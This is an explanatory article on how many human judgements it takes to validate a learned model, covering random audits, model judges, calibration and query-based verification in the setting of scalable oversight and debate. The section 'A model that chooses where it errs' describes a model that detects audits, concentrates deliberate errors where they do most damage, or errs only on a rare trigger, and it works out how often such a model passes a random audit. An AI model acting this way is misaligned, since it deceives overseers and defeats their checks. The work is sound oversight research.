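# How many human judgements are needed to validate what a learned model has generalised

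## What is being checked and what counts as one human judgement

Validating a machine-learning model means establishing that its answers are correct on cases outside its training data. A computer can check the answers for some tasks, such as determining who won a game of Go from the final position. Other tasks have no such test because the correct answer is whatever a competent person would say after looking carefully, such as whether a contract clause is ambiguous or a scientific study has a clear flaw. People then have to judge the answers, and because they are slow and expensive, it matters how often they have to be asked. Researchers treat this as part of scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot efficiently judge.

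### Ten thousand studies

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students. She has a model mark each of 10,000 studies as sound or flawed, and the sound ones will go into a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the results of many studies. One human judgement is an expert's verdict on one study, so checking all of the model's marks would take 10,000 judgements.

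The case adapts an example from Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024). In the original, a researcher gives a language model a plan in plain English: search the literature, leave out any study with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised controlled trials that measure final exam performance after at least six weeks, then run the statistics. Much of this is nearly mechanical, but a person has to decide whether a flaw is "clear", so a model following the plan must predict, for each study, what an expert would have answered. Brown-Cohen and Irving see no obvious reason to trust these predictions unchecked, and checking every one is prohibitively expensive. They don't specify the number of studies; 10,000 is a convenient figure.

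Agreement with the training data is not enough to validate a model's marks on new studies. Suppose the model learned from several hundred studies that experts had already judged, and it reproduces every one of those verdicts. There are 2^10,000 ways to mark 10,000 new studies as sound or flawed, and all of them are compatible with a perfect record on the old ones. The model's marks on the new studies are a generalisation, because it inferred a rule from the examples and applied it to studies nobody has checked. It may have learned to mark studies as flawed when they lack a control group. But if the flawed studies in its training set also happened to be short, it may have learned to mark short papers as flawed instead. The two rules give different marks only on long papers without a control group and short papers with one.

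*Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, states that training sets fix behaviour only on the narrow slice of inputs they contain, and that infinitely many functions fit that slice but differ elsewhere. This follows from counting and needs no experiment. Which of these functions a model learns depends on its inductive biases, the preferences introduced by its architecture, its optimiser and the order of its training data. How a given design choice shapes these biases is an empirical question, which UK AISI lists as open. A clean training record therefore cannot replace a check, though it may well be a reason to expect the model to pass.

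### The person as an oracle

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle as a simple stand-in for the expert. An oracle, a concept from computational complexity, is a black box that answers any question in a single step. Formally, it is a function O from strings of l bits to {0, 1}. In the example, the string is the text of a study and the bit is the expert's verdict.

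With a black box, the checker may submit questions and read the answers but may not look inside. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes an oracle as a function whose inner workings we cannot see, and also uses oracles to represent external databases such as the web. This description suits an expert who can recognise a bad study when she reads one but could not write a program to find them. The restriction also excludes any method of checking that needs an explicit formula for the correct answer.

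The model also idealises the expert in other ways. In its simplest form, she never tires, always gives the same reply to the same question, and is correct by stipulation. If f(x) denotes the correct answer on case x, then f(x) = O(x). Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat a version in which each reply is a fresh random draw. Real judges err in less convenient ways, which changes the number of judgements needed. Anyone who assumes that human input is reliable has to defend that assumption. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), which outlines how a developer might argue that a system is safe, lists separately the assumption that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough over the relevant distribution of questions.

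In the formal model, every party may consult the oracle, including the AI systems. When an AI system does so, the consultation stands for a prediction of what a person would say, based on what the system learned earlier. Only the verifier, the party that does the checking, puts its questions to a human rater. Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore count only the verifier's questions as human judgements. The 10,000 marks in the example are predictions, so they add nothing to this count, while an expert's verdict on any one of them adds one.

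### Rule, hypothesis class, ε and δ

A rule, or hypothesis, is a function h from cases to answers. The model's way of marking studies is a rule in this sense even if it can't be put into words.

A hypothesis class H is a set of such rules. A toy class for the studies would be "flawed if it has fewer than k participants", with one rule for each k. Sometimes we assume that H contains the correct rule, so ruling out all its rivals is enough to identify it. In other cases we make no such assumption and use H only as a standard of comparison. This affects what counts as a good rule. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rule that errs 15 per cent of the time, which may be excellent or very poor by the standard of its class.

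The error rate ε is the share of cases, drawn from a stated distribution D, on which the rule disagrees with the correct answer:

ε = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

If D gives each of the 10,000 studies the same probability, 100 wrong marks make ε = 0.01. Theorists commonly also use ε for the upper limit they want on the error rate, so "a check with ε = 0.01" usually means a check meant to catch any rule with an error rate above 1 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues instead write L(h) for the error rate of a rule and L(H) for the lowest error rate in the class (strictly, the infimum), and call h good when L(h) ≤ L(H) + ε. Here ε is the permitted excess over L(H). When the class contains a perfect rule, L(H) is zero and the excess equals the error rate.

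The failure probability δ is the chance that a check reaches the wrong verdict. Most checks involve luck. An expert who looks at a few randomly chosen studies may happen to see only ones the model got right and pass a bad rule, or see unusually many errors and fail a good one. If a check with δ = 0.05 were repeated many times with fresh random samples, it would be wrong at most about one time in twenty. Unlike ε, which describes the rule, δ describes the check. If an expert who never makes mistakes read all 10,000 studies, her check would have δ = 0 even if she found that the model was wrong on a third of them.

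The standard theory of learning from examples, which goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work, is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. Protocols in this tradition, such as one in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), take δ and ε as explicit inputs, and the number of judged examples required depends on both.

### Four tasks that share a vocabulary

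The number of human judgements needed depends on what they are for. Researchers use them for at least four purposes and often describe these purposes in the same words.

Learning produces a rule from judged examples, while validation decides whether to accept a rule that somebody else supplies. Goldwasser and colleagues ask when validating needs less data than learning, and they compare this with the old question of whether it is easier to verify a solution than to find one. In their commercial example, a client buys a model from a company that promises big servers and excellent data. Even if the company could prove that it ran the training program exactly as agreed, the client would not know whether the model was any good, because the data might be skewed and a model can perform badly even after flawless training on flawless data. *Refereed Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between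 verifying that a particular learning algorithm ran properly and evaluating an opaque model with no knowledge of its training. The caffeine researcher is in the client's position, since the training is over and she wants to know whether the resulting marks are any good.

Deciding one disputed answer is a narrower task. For example, one model labels study 4,127 sound, another labels it flawed, and someone must decide which is right. A single answer can also depend on many judgements. "Caffeine improves learning" is one yes-or-no claim, but it rests on all 10,000 marks and the statistics computed from them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the everyday form of the task, in which a person using a model decides whether to accept one of its answers. Deciding correctly about one answer may leave the rule behind it untested on other cases.

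When a model is trained on human verdicts, each verdict is a reward meant to change the model. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate for this purpose. Two agents take turns making short statements about a question, a human judges which of them gave the most true and useful information, and the agents learn by playing against themselves. Since a debate also produces a verdict on the question, it is easy to confuse rewarding the model with answering the question. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the two by testing debate as a way to label rewards rather than to recover answers. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) distinguish designing a training process that teaches a model the right function from checking that a trained model computes it, and argue that theorists of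 oversight have mostly studied the checking.

This distinction changes the number of human judgements needed. If a protocol settles any disputed answer with one human judgement, the researcher who applies it separately to each of the 10,000 marks needs 10,000 judgements, no fewer than she would need without it. If she applies it once, to a dispute over the conclusion of the meta-analysis, she needs one. In training, the total is the number of judgements per debate multiplied by the number of debates the models need in order to learn, which the protocol alone does not determine. After training, the number of human judgements can drop to zero. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the models still debate when they are in use, but no person takes part, and the first model's answer stands unless its opponent points out a flaw.

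### Three claims about a rule

A successful check may support any of these claims, in rising order of ambition:

1. The rule is right on this case: h(x) = f(x) for one given x.
2. The rule is right on most cases from a distribution: Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D.
3. The rule is right on every case: h(x) = f(x) for all x.

The claim about every case implies the other two, but the claim about most cases does not imply that any particular case is right. A researcher who knows that at most 1 per cent of the marks are wrong still does not know whether the mark for study 4,127 is wrong. A bound on the error rate ε can sometimes establish the claim about every case. With 10,000 equally likely studies, ε can only be a multiple of 0.0001, so a guarantee that it is below 0.0001 is a guarantee that every study in the pile is marked correctly. This argument does not extend to studies that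 nobody has written yet.

A claim about most cases also covers only the distribution for which it was established. If the researcher establishes it for the 10,000 studies at hand and then uses the model on a different literature, the guarantee no longer applies. UK AISI lists such shifts among the ways a model can do well in training and act badly later. It also lists settings where a single error could cause large-scale harm, for which "most" is the wrong standard.

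Even within the distribution, it matters where the errors fall. UK AISI's alignment team notes in its research agenda that standard learning theory treats failures as randomly distributed, whereas a sufficiently advanced model might choose them strategically. An error rate of 1 per cent allows 100 wrong marks. If these were scattered at random, they would probably do the meta-analysis little harm. But if the model wrongly included 100 badly flawed studies that all reported large benefits from caffeine, the pooled result could move a long way at the same ε. This is a hypothetical worst case, but a bound on ε does not rule it out.

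### What the count leaves out

The number of judgements is a convenient unit because it is the same across very different schemes, but it is crude. One problem is that it ignores the size of each question, so counts are comparable only between schemes that ask questions of similar size. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) considers a hypothetical model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and outputs one bit for each law, indicating whether the company broke it. An expert who checked a single bit in the straightforward way would have to read the records herself, yet this would count as one judgement, the same as a glance at one sentence. The caffeine researcher could likewise replace "is this study sound?" with ten short questions about randomisation, dropouts and so on, which would increase her count tenfold but might reduce the expert's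 hours.

A count of judgements also leaves out the judges' expertise. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* names expertise, cost and time as separate limits on what people can evaluate, and a count measures none of them directly. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe Robert Moses, who never held elected office but drafted laws for New York State in which a few well-placed phrases gave him enormous power. The legislators who voted for the laws did not notice the phrases. Each legislator's approval would count as one human judgement, the same as the opinion of a lawyer who had spotted them.

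Computation is counted separately from human judgements. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a debate protocol by three quantities: the debating models' running time, the verifier's running time and the number of questions to the oracle. Only the last is a count of human judgements. Chen and colleagues likewise list the verifier's time, its questions and the number of rounds of conversation in separate columns. A scheme that needs few judgements can still require an impractical amount of computation, usually because a model has to write out its reasoning in steps small enough for a person to judge. Brown-Cohen and Irving concede that this written-out reasoning may be far too long to produce even when the model's own route to the answer is short. Breaking the reasoning up piece by piece means that only a small part ever needs writing out, but it leaves the problem of obfuscated arguments,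 which contain an error that neither debater can locate.

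## Auditing a learned rule on a random sample

The most direct way to check a learned rule is to draw cases at random, have a person judge them and compare her judgements with the model's answers. This audit doesn't require a hypothesis class, access to the training data or a second model. It can support the claim that the rule is right in most cases, with an error rate below ε, and a short calculation gives the number of judgements needed.

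### The zero-failure test

In the strictest audit, the researcher draws n studies independently from D, the expert judges each one, and the model passes only if she agrees with every mark. Suppose the model's true error rate is ε or more. Each randomly drawn study then misses the errors with probability at most 1 − ε. The draws are independent, so all n of them miss with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. This is the chance that a bad rule passes, and the researcher wants it to be no larger than δ:

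(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which gives n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the right-hand side is 2.996/0.01005, or just over 298, so she needs 299 judgements with no disagreements. For small ε, the formula is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. At 95 per cent confidence, this is about 3/ε, because ln 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Error rate to rule out | δ = 5% | δ = 1% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
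| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| one in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 6.9 million |

Raising the confidence takes few extra judgements because δ enters the formula through a logarithm. Lowering the error rate takes many more, since dividing ε by ten multiplies the judgements by ten. The size of the pile does not appear in the formula, so 299 judgements are enough for 10,000 studies or ten million. If the expert never reads the same study twice, a small pile needs slightly fewer, and the caffeine researcher needs 294. Checking that every mark is right takes far more. If exactly one of the 10,000 marks is wrong, an expert who reads n studies finds it with probability n/10,000, so 95 per cent confidence that no mark is wrong takes 9,500 judgements.

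In this test δ covers only the risk of passing a bad rule, and good rules often fail. A model with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, gets through 299 judgements without an error only 22 per cent of the time. The researcher can allow one error, which raises the number of judgements to 473. A model with an error rate of 0.1 per cent then passes 92 per cent of the time, up from 74 per cent. But she has to choose how many errors to allow before she starts. If she keeps repeating the zero-error audit on fresh studies until the model passes, a rule with an error rate of 1 per cent has about a 64 per cent chance of passing within twenty attempts.

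All these numbers also assume an expert who is always right.

### Estimating the error rate

A pass shows that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent but does not measure it. For a measurement, the researcher can use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent observations is likely to stray from its expected value. If ε is the true error rate and ε̂ is the share of errors in a sample of n, then

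Pr[|ε̂ − ε| ≥ t] ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ)/(2t²). To be within one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, she needs about 18,450 judgements. That is more than the number of studies in her pile and about sixty times as many judgements as the zero-failure test requires.

Part of the difference arises because the number of judgements depends on the inverse square of the margin t, so halving t quadruples the number. The rest arises because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, including 50 per cent, where samples vary most. If the researcher already knew that the error rate was near 1 per cent, the usual normal approximation would require only about 380 judgements, though this figure is rough because such a sample contains about four errors. The zero-failure test also needs fewer judgements because it only has to distinguish a rate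 near zero from one above the limit, and samples from a rule that rarely errs vary little.

### Many rules, one sample

An expert's verdict on a study gives the correct answer f(x), which a computer can compare with the answers of any number of rules, so one sample can test them all. Suppose the researcher has 1,000 candidate models and wants to be 95 per cent sure that no model with an error rate of 1 per cent or more passes. Each bad model passes with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. By the union bound, the chance that at least one passes is no more than the sum of these probabilities, so she needs 1,000·(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ, which 986 judgements satisfy. Separate samples of 299 for each model would require 299,000 judgements and would still let some bad models through. A million candidates would need a shared sample of only 1,673.

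Since the guarantee covers all 1,000 models at once, the researcher may pick any model that passed after seeing the results. She may not add a model built after somebody looked at the sample, because (1 − ε)^n is the probability that random draws miss a rule's errors only if the rule already existed when she made the draws. A model given the 299 audited studies with their verdicts could memorise those and mark every other study wrongly, so it would be certain to pass despite being wrong on 97 per cent of the pile. Applying the union bound to everything the model might have learned does not help, because covering all 2^10,000 ways to mark the pile would take about 690,000 judgements.

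The sample therefore must not influence training, even indirectly. If developers retrain a model after each failed audit and test it again on the same studies, the rule comes to depend on the sample. Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, notes that repeated use exhausts fixed test suites in this way, and proposes a check for updated models that needs fewer human judgements. Where the old and new versions give the same answer, both are right or both are wrong, so their error rates can differ by at most d, the share of cases on which they disagree. Measuring d takes no human judgement. If retraining changes 50 of the 10,000 marks, the error rate has risen by at most half a percentage point.

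When that limit is too loose, the expert judges a sample of the changed marks only. The number of judgements needed to rule out a rise of t then grows as d²/t², compared with d/t² for an auditor who ignores the disagreements. Balachandran proves that no procedure can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. In replays of recorded data, audits that needed any labels used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for uniform sampling. The theory assumes independent cases from one distribution and answers that are either right or wrong, which fits the researcher's marks but not open-ended text graded by a judge. The audit can show only that the new version is no worse than the old one, whose mistakes it may share.

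### Stretching the sample with a model judge

A model judge is a language model that grades another model's answers. The researcher could have one check all 10,000 marks for almost nothing, but it makes mistakes of its own. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uses a small human sample to correct for them. With invented numbers, it works as follows:

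1. The expert judges 500 randomly drawn studies and finds 50 wrong marks, or 10 per cent.
2. The model judge checks the same 500 marks and reports 60 as wrong, or 12 per cent, so it overcounts by two points.
3. The model judge checks the other 9,500 marks and reports 11 per cent as wrong.
4. The researcher subtracts the overcount and estimates the error rate at 9 per cent.

Let Y be 1 when the expert finds a mark wrong and 0 otherwise, and let g be the same for the model judge. The estimated share of wrong marks is the average of g over the N cases the expert did not judge, minus the average of g − Y over the n cases the expert did judge. The 95 per cent confidence interval is this estimate plus or minus 1.96·√(Var(g − Y)/n + Var(g)/N).

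The estimate is unbiased however bad the model judge is, because the human sample is used to measure the judge's bias. A better judge makes the estimate more precise. If the expert and the model judge disagreed on 20 of the 500 marks, the interval is about ±1.9 points, against ±2.6 for the expert's verdicts alone. Without the model judge, she would have needed about 1,000 judgements to get an interval that narrow. The method assumes that the judged and unjudged cases come from the same distribution and that the model judge did not learn from the 500 verdicts. This version of the interval also relies on a normal approximation, which is poor when the sample contains only a handful of errors.

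So the model judge doubled the effective size of the expert's sample in this example. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge can at most double it when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. They show that a model judge can multiply the effective number of human judgements by at most 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. They also show that r² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the human at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is then at most two, so the judge saves at most half of the human judgements, no matter how many verdicts it produces.

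High agreement between the judge and the expert is worth little. Suppose the model is wrong on 1 per cent of studies and the judge agrees with the expert on 99 per cent. A judge that approves every mark reaches this level of agreement but is useless. A much better judge with the same agreement flags 2 per cent of the marks, including all the wrong ones. The unflagged marks are then all correct, and each flagged mark is equally likely to be right or wrong. The remaining variance is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005, compared with 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 without the judge, a reduction by a factor of just under two.

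The theorem assumes yes-or-no verdicts, cases sampled uniformly at random, and an unbiased estimator that doesn't model how difficulty varies between cases. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that report probabilities, but only for PPI, not for every unbiased estimator. If the judge makes a fraction c as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 2/c, so a judge with half the model's errors could in principle save three quarters of the human judgements. In their experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the best possible gain from yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The theorem depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it also applies to newer models. Because it concerns the variance of an estimate, it does not imply that a model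 judge could cut the zero-failure test from 299 judgements to 150.

### Replies to the factor of two

Some later results are more pessimistic. The limit of two assumes that the researcher knows how much weight to give the model judge, but in practice she has to estimate this from the same few human verdicts. *PPI++* (2023), a tuned version of the method, estimates the weight automatically, and with enough human labels it never does worse than the labels alone. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the tuned method helps only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.2 for 27 labels and 0.1 for 102. A model judge should easily meet it in an audit of several hundred cases, but may not in an audit of twenty.

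A model judge's error rates may need to be measured again, with fresh human judgements, when the system it judges changes. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested whether old error rates could be reused for new versions of coding agents, with software test results as the correct answers. Correcting a new version's score with the judge's error rates on the old version raised the error in comparing the two from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points, because the unchanged judge was more likely to accept failed patches from more capable agents. Fresh labels on both versions' outputs avoid this problem, but the judge then adds little. With 80 labelled tasks, it narrowed the interval by 5 per cent, about as much as nine more labels would have. The paper is a single-author preprint, and human review of the patches is still pending.

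There is more to gain from dropping the assumption of uniform sampling. In the example with the 2 per cent of flagged marks, the expert would do best to spend most of her time on those. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this without biasing the estimate. The higher the model judge's expected error on a case, the more likely that case is to go to the human, and each human correction is weighted by the inverse of that probability. The paper also derives the best probability to use when it has to be the same for every case. With the invented numbers above and a model judge a thousand times cheaper than the expert, it is about 3 per cent. If the judge's mean squared error is close to the variance of the human verdicts, every case should go to the human. Varying the probability helps only if some cases are much harder for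 the judge than others and the researcher can tell which. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) likewise assigns more human ratings to the kinds of case where the model's ratings predict them poorly, and calculates how many human ratings a study needs for a chosen statistical power.

None of these methods directly replaces the pass mark of the zero-failure test, though Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, construct a threshold test around a model judge. They use a small human sample to estimate how often the judge flags wrong answers and how often it flags right ones, then convert the limit on the error rate into a limit on the share of flagged answers. They prove that this can beat a test on the human sample alone if the judge is good enough. That condition is hard to meet when the error limit is strict. If a judge flags 90 per cent of wrong answers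 and 3 per cent of right ones, a model with an error rate of 1 per cent would have 3.87 per cent of its answers flagged and a perfect model 3 per cent, a gap of 0.87 points. With 300 human judgements, the estimate of the judge's false-alarm rate has a standard error of about one point, which is larger than that gap. Their own illustration uses a much looser error limit of 25 per cent.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) describes a method that needs no human judgements. It combines several imperfect measurements of each case and assumes that their errors are independent once one accounts for the true answer and observable features of the task. Models trained on similar data may well share mistakes that those features don't explain, and the paper recommends methods that use human labels when people can supply them and independence is doubtful.

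### Conformal calibration

Conformal methods use human judgements to decide when a model may act on its own answer. In the simplest version, an expert judges n calibration studies, and the researcher records the probability the model gave to the wrong mark in each. The highest of these values is q. On a new study, the model may rule out a mark only if it gives the opposite mark a probability above q. If it can't rule out either mark, the study goes to the expert. The model rules out the correct mark only if the new study's value is higher than all n calibration values. If the new study is the same kind as the calibration studies, the probability of this is at most 1/(n + 1). A 5 per cent limit therefore takes 19 judgements, and a 1 per cent limit takes 99.

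The calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together does not change their joint distribution. Using 99 judgements instead of 299 gives a weaker guarantee. The 1 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the researcher might have drawn, and with 99 judgements up to 37 per cent of those sets leave the true rate above 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure that the true rate is at most 1 per cent for the set she actually has, she needs (0.99)^n ≤ 0.05, which again requires 299 judgements.

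Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop exchangeability. Their system chooses between an AI agent's proposed actions and a safe default, using a caution parameter λ that it updates after every action:

λ_new = λ + η(loss − α).

Here α is the target rate of harmful outcomes and η is a step size. With α = 1 per cent and a loss of 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, one harmful action raises λ as much as 99 harmless ones lower it, so harm cannot stay above the target for long. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an adversary picks. The method needs a safe default and a reliable report of the loss after every action. If only a person can tell whether an action was harmful, it needs one human judgement per action for as long as the system runs. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so an early or rare disaster is still possible.

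### Deployment cases from another distribution

A change of distribution is a serious problem for an ordinary audit. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the pile are crossover trials, in which each participant takes both caffeine and a placebo at different times, and the model gets every one of them wrong. The model passes the zero-failure test 22 per cent of the time, and passing is the correct result because its error rate is under the 1 per cent limit. But in another literature where half of the studies are crossover trials, the same model is wrong half the time.

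If no kind of case is more than w times as common in deployment as in the audit, the error rate can grow at most w-fold. A researcher who wants to keep it below 1 per cent after a tenfold shift must therefore show in the audit that it is below 0.1 per cent, which takes 2,995 judgements. No number of judgements can cover kinds of study that were absent from the audited pile. A fresh audit on the new literature restores the guarantee and takes as many judgements as the first. Developers can also keep training the model on cases as they arrive, but UK AISI points out that this limits only the average error. It lists holding the error rate at ε during deployment as an open problem.

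### A model that chooses where it errs

The zero-failure bound holds whatever the cause of a model's errors, even if they are deliberate, provided the model's marks cannot depend on which cases the expert will check. The researcher can ensure this by collecting all 10,000 marks before she draws her sample. This is harder to ensure for a model in continuous use, which might detect an audit and make fewer errors until it ends.

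Even when the sample is hidden, a model can make errors only in the cases where they do most damage. UK AISI calls this the worst case for safety. If the model falsifies the 30 marks that would most distort the meta-analysis, an audit of 299 studies misses all of them about 40 per cent of the time. If it errs only on a trigger that occurs once in 10,000 cases, it passes the same audit 97 per cent of the time.

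The researcher can reduce the damage by drawing studies in proportion to their number of participants. Finding no errors in 299 judgements then shows that wrongly marked studies account for less than 1 per cent of all participants, rather than less than 1 per cent of all studies, so the model can do little extra damage by concentrating its errors on the large studies. This requires knowing in advance how much harm an error on each case could do, which is plausible for a meta-analysis but much less so for an AI system that writes software or gives advice.

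Random audits are impractical where a single error is intolerable. To expect less than one error in T uses, the researcher needs an error rate below 1/T. The zero-failure test for that rate takes about 3T judgements, while checking every output would take only T. She can instead limit the effect of an error. UK AISI asks whether developers can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining ε of cases, and suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect. Averaging helps with errors that vary from one output to the next, but not with a model that gives the same wrong answer whenever its trigger is present.

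## Checking a rule with chosen questions

A random audit of 299 studies can show that a model's marks are mostly right, but showing that every mark is right takes almost as many judgements as there are studies. If the researcher knows something about the form of the correct rule and chooses her cases accordingly, a handful of judgements may prove a rule correct on every case, including studies that nobody has written yet. The proof holds only if her assumption about the correct rule is true, and the number of judgements needed varies enormously with that assumption.

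### Membership and equivalence queries

*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) describes a learner who tries to identify an unknown set, such as the set of sound studies, by asking questions of an oracle. In a membership query, the learner picks one case and asks whether it belongs to the set. In an equivalence query, she proposes a whole rule. The oracle answers yes if the rule classifies every case correctly, and otherwise returns a counterexample, a case the rule gets wrong.

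Angluin illustrates this with poker, where the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. A membership query might ask whether a pair of twos beats a pair of jacks. An equivalence query might propose that the first hand wins exactly when it contains two or three cards of equal value. The oracle could reject this with the counterexample of a pair of twos against a pair of jacks, since the twos fit the description but lose. The learner doesn't choose the counterexample, so her method has to work with any of them.

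Suppose now that each study has 20 yes/no features, such as a control group or random allocation, and that a study is sound if it has every feature on some list. A learner who doesn't know the list can find it with equivalence queries:

1. She proposes that all 20 features are necessary.
2. If this is wrong, the counterexample is a sound study that lacks some of the features, and she strikes those off.
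3. She proposes the shorter list and continues until the oracle says yes.

Her list always contains every necessary feature, so it can only be too strict. Each counterexample removes at least one feature, so she needs at most 20 counterexamples.

A membership query takes one human judgement, but an equivalence query can take many more, because an expert has to check all 10,000 marks to confirm that they are right.

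### Random examples in place of an equivalence query

Angluin concedes that a human expert may be unable to answer equivalence queries correctly, and suggests random testing as a practical substitute. The learner tests each proposed rule on a fresh random sample and uses the first disagreement with the expert as the counterexample. If there are no disagreements, the learner accepts the rule.

Because repeated audits of a fixed size would eventually let a bad rule through, Angluin makes each test longer than the one before. The i-th test uses

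q_i = (1/ε)·(ln(1/δ) + i·ln 2)

judgements, rounded up. *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) spells out the argument. A rule with an error rate of at least ε survives the i-th test with probability at most (1 − ε)^q_i, which is no more than e^(−ε·q_i), and the formula makes this at most δ/2^i. The risks over all tests add up to at most δ/2 + δ/4 + δ/8 + …, which is δ. So the learner may propose as many rules as she likes, and the chance that she ever accepts a bad one stays below δ.

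For ε = 1 per cent and δ = 5 per cent, the first test takes 369 judgements, the second 439 and the tenth 993. The first test takes more than the usual 299 judgements mainly because it can use only half of δ. Ten proposals take at most 6,813 judgements in total, and usually fewer, because a test stops at the first disagreement.

The substitution gives confidence about most cases instead of certainty about every case. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) also makes this distinction.

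### Specifying sets and teaching dimension

To prove with membership queries alone that a rule is right everywhere, the researcher needs a set of cases that rules out every rival rule. *Specifying a positive threshold function via extremal points* (2017) defines such a set formally. A set of cases S is a specifying set for a rule h in a class H if h is the only rule in H that gives h's answers on S. The size of the smallest such set is the specification number of h.

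Verification takes exactly this many judgements. If the correct rule is in H and the expert's answers match h on a specifying set, the correct rule must be h. If the researcher asks about a set that is not specifying, some rival rule in H gives the same answers as h, and she can't tell which of them is correct. Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help, because she asks the same questions whenever every answer confirms h.

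Suppose the model claims that k is 50 in the toy class of rules "a study is flawed if it has fewer than k participants". Two judgements can verify this. If the expert calls a study with 49 participants flawed and one with 50 sound, k must be 50. Learning k from scratch, with 1,024 possible values, would take the researcher ten judgements, each halving the range.

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, arrived at the same quantity by asking how many examples a helpful teacher must show so that any learner who picks a rule consistent with them picks the right one. Such examples form a specifying set. The teaching dimension of a class is the largest specification number of any rule in it. They point out that learning a class by membership queries takes at least this many questions in the worst case, because the questions that leave a learner certain of a rule form a specifying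 set for it. Verifying a rule therefore never takes more judgements than learning it with certainty.

Finding the smallest specifying set can be computationally hard, but it requires no human judgement. Goldman and Kearns show that the problem is equivalent to minimum set cover, where each case covers the rivals it would rule out. No known algorithm solves this efficiently in general, but a greedy method that always picks the case ruling out the most remaining rivals finds a set whose size is within a logarithmic factor of the minimum.

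### Three features out of twenty

Suppose the model's rule is that a study is sound exactly when it has three of the 20 features: random allocation, a control group and a follow-up of at least six weeks. The researcher assumes that the correct rule is a conjunction of positive features, meaning that a study is sound if it has every feature on a certain list and flawed otherwise. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible lists.

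Four chosen judgements verify the claim:

1. The expert judges a study that has the three features and none of the other 17. If she calls it sound, nothing else is on the list.
2. She judges a study that has every feature except random allocation. If she calls it flawed, random allocation is on the list.
3. She judges a study that lacks only a control group.
4. She judges a study that lacks only the six-week follow-up.

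If she also calls the last two flawed, the list consists of exactly the three features. Goldman and Kearns prove that, in general, a rule that uses r out of n features takes min(r + 1, n) judgements to check.

Three judgements would not be enough. The expert has to call at least one study sound, since otherwise a rule that requires all 20 features would match all her answers. She also has to call at least three flawed. If she called only two flawed, each would lack at least one of the three features. A rule that requires only one of these missing features from each study, at most two in total, would mark both studies flawed and every study with all three features sound. It would therefore match all her answers without being the model's rule.

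If the researcher has no proposed list to check, learning the list takes 20 judgements. For each feature, the researcher asks about a study that lacks only that feature, and the feature is on the list exactly when the expert calls the study flawed. No method can guarantee finding the list with fewer judgements, because 19 yes-or-no answers have only 2^19 possible outcomes and there are 2^20 possible lists. If the cases are random instead of chosen, the union bound shows that 1,678 judgements are enough for an error rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, but the list might still be slightly wrong.

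Verifying the model's rule without assuming anything about the correct one takes 1,048,576 judgements, one for each pattern of features. If the expert skips even one pattern, the correct rule could differ from the model's on that pattern and her answers would not reveal it. At ten minutes a judgement, she would need about 87 working years.

Several assumptions lie between these two, and the number of judgements for the same claim depends heavily on which one the researcher can defend.

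| What the researcher assumes about the correct rule | Judgements to verify the model's claim |
|---|---|
| It demands exactly three features | 1 |
| It demands some list of features | 4 |
| Extra features never turn a sound study into a flawed one | 4 |
| It demands some features and may forbid others | 5 |
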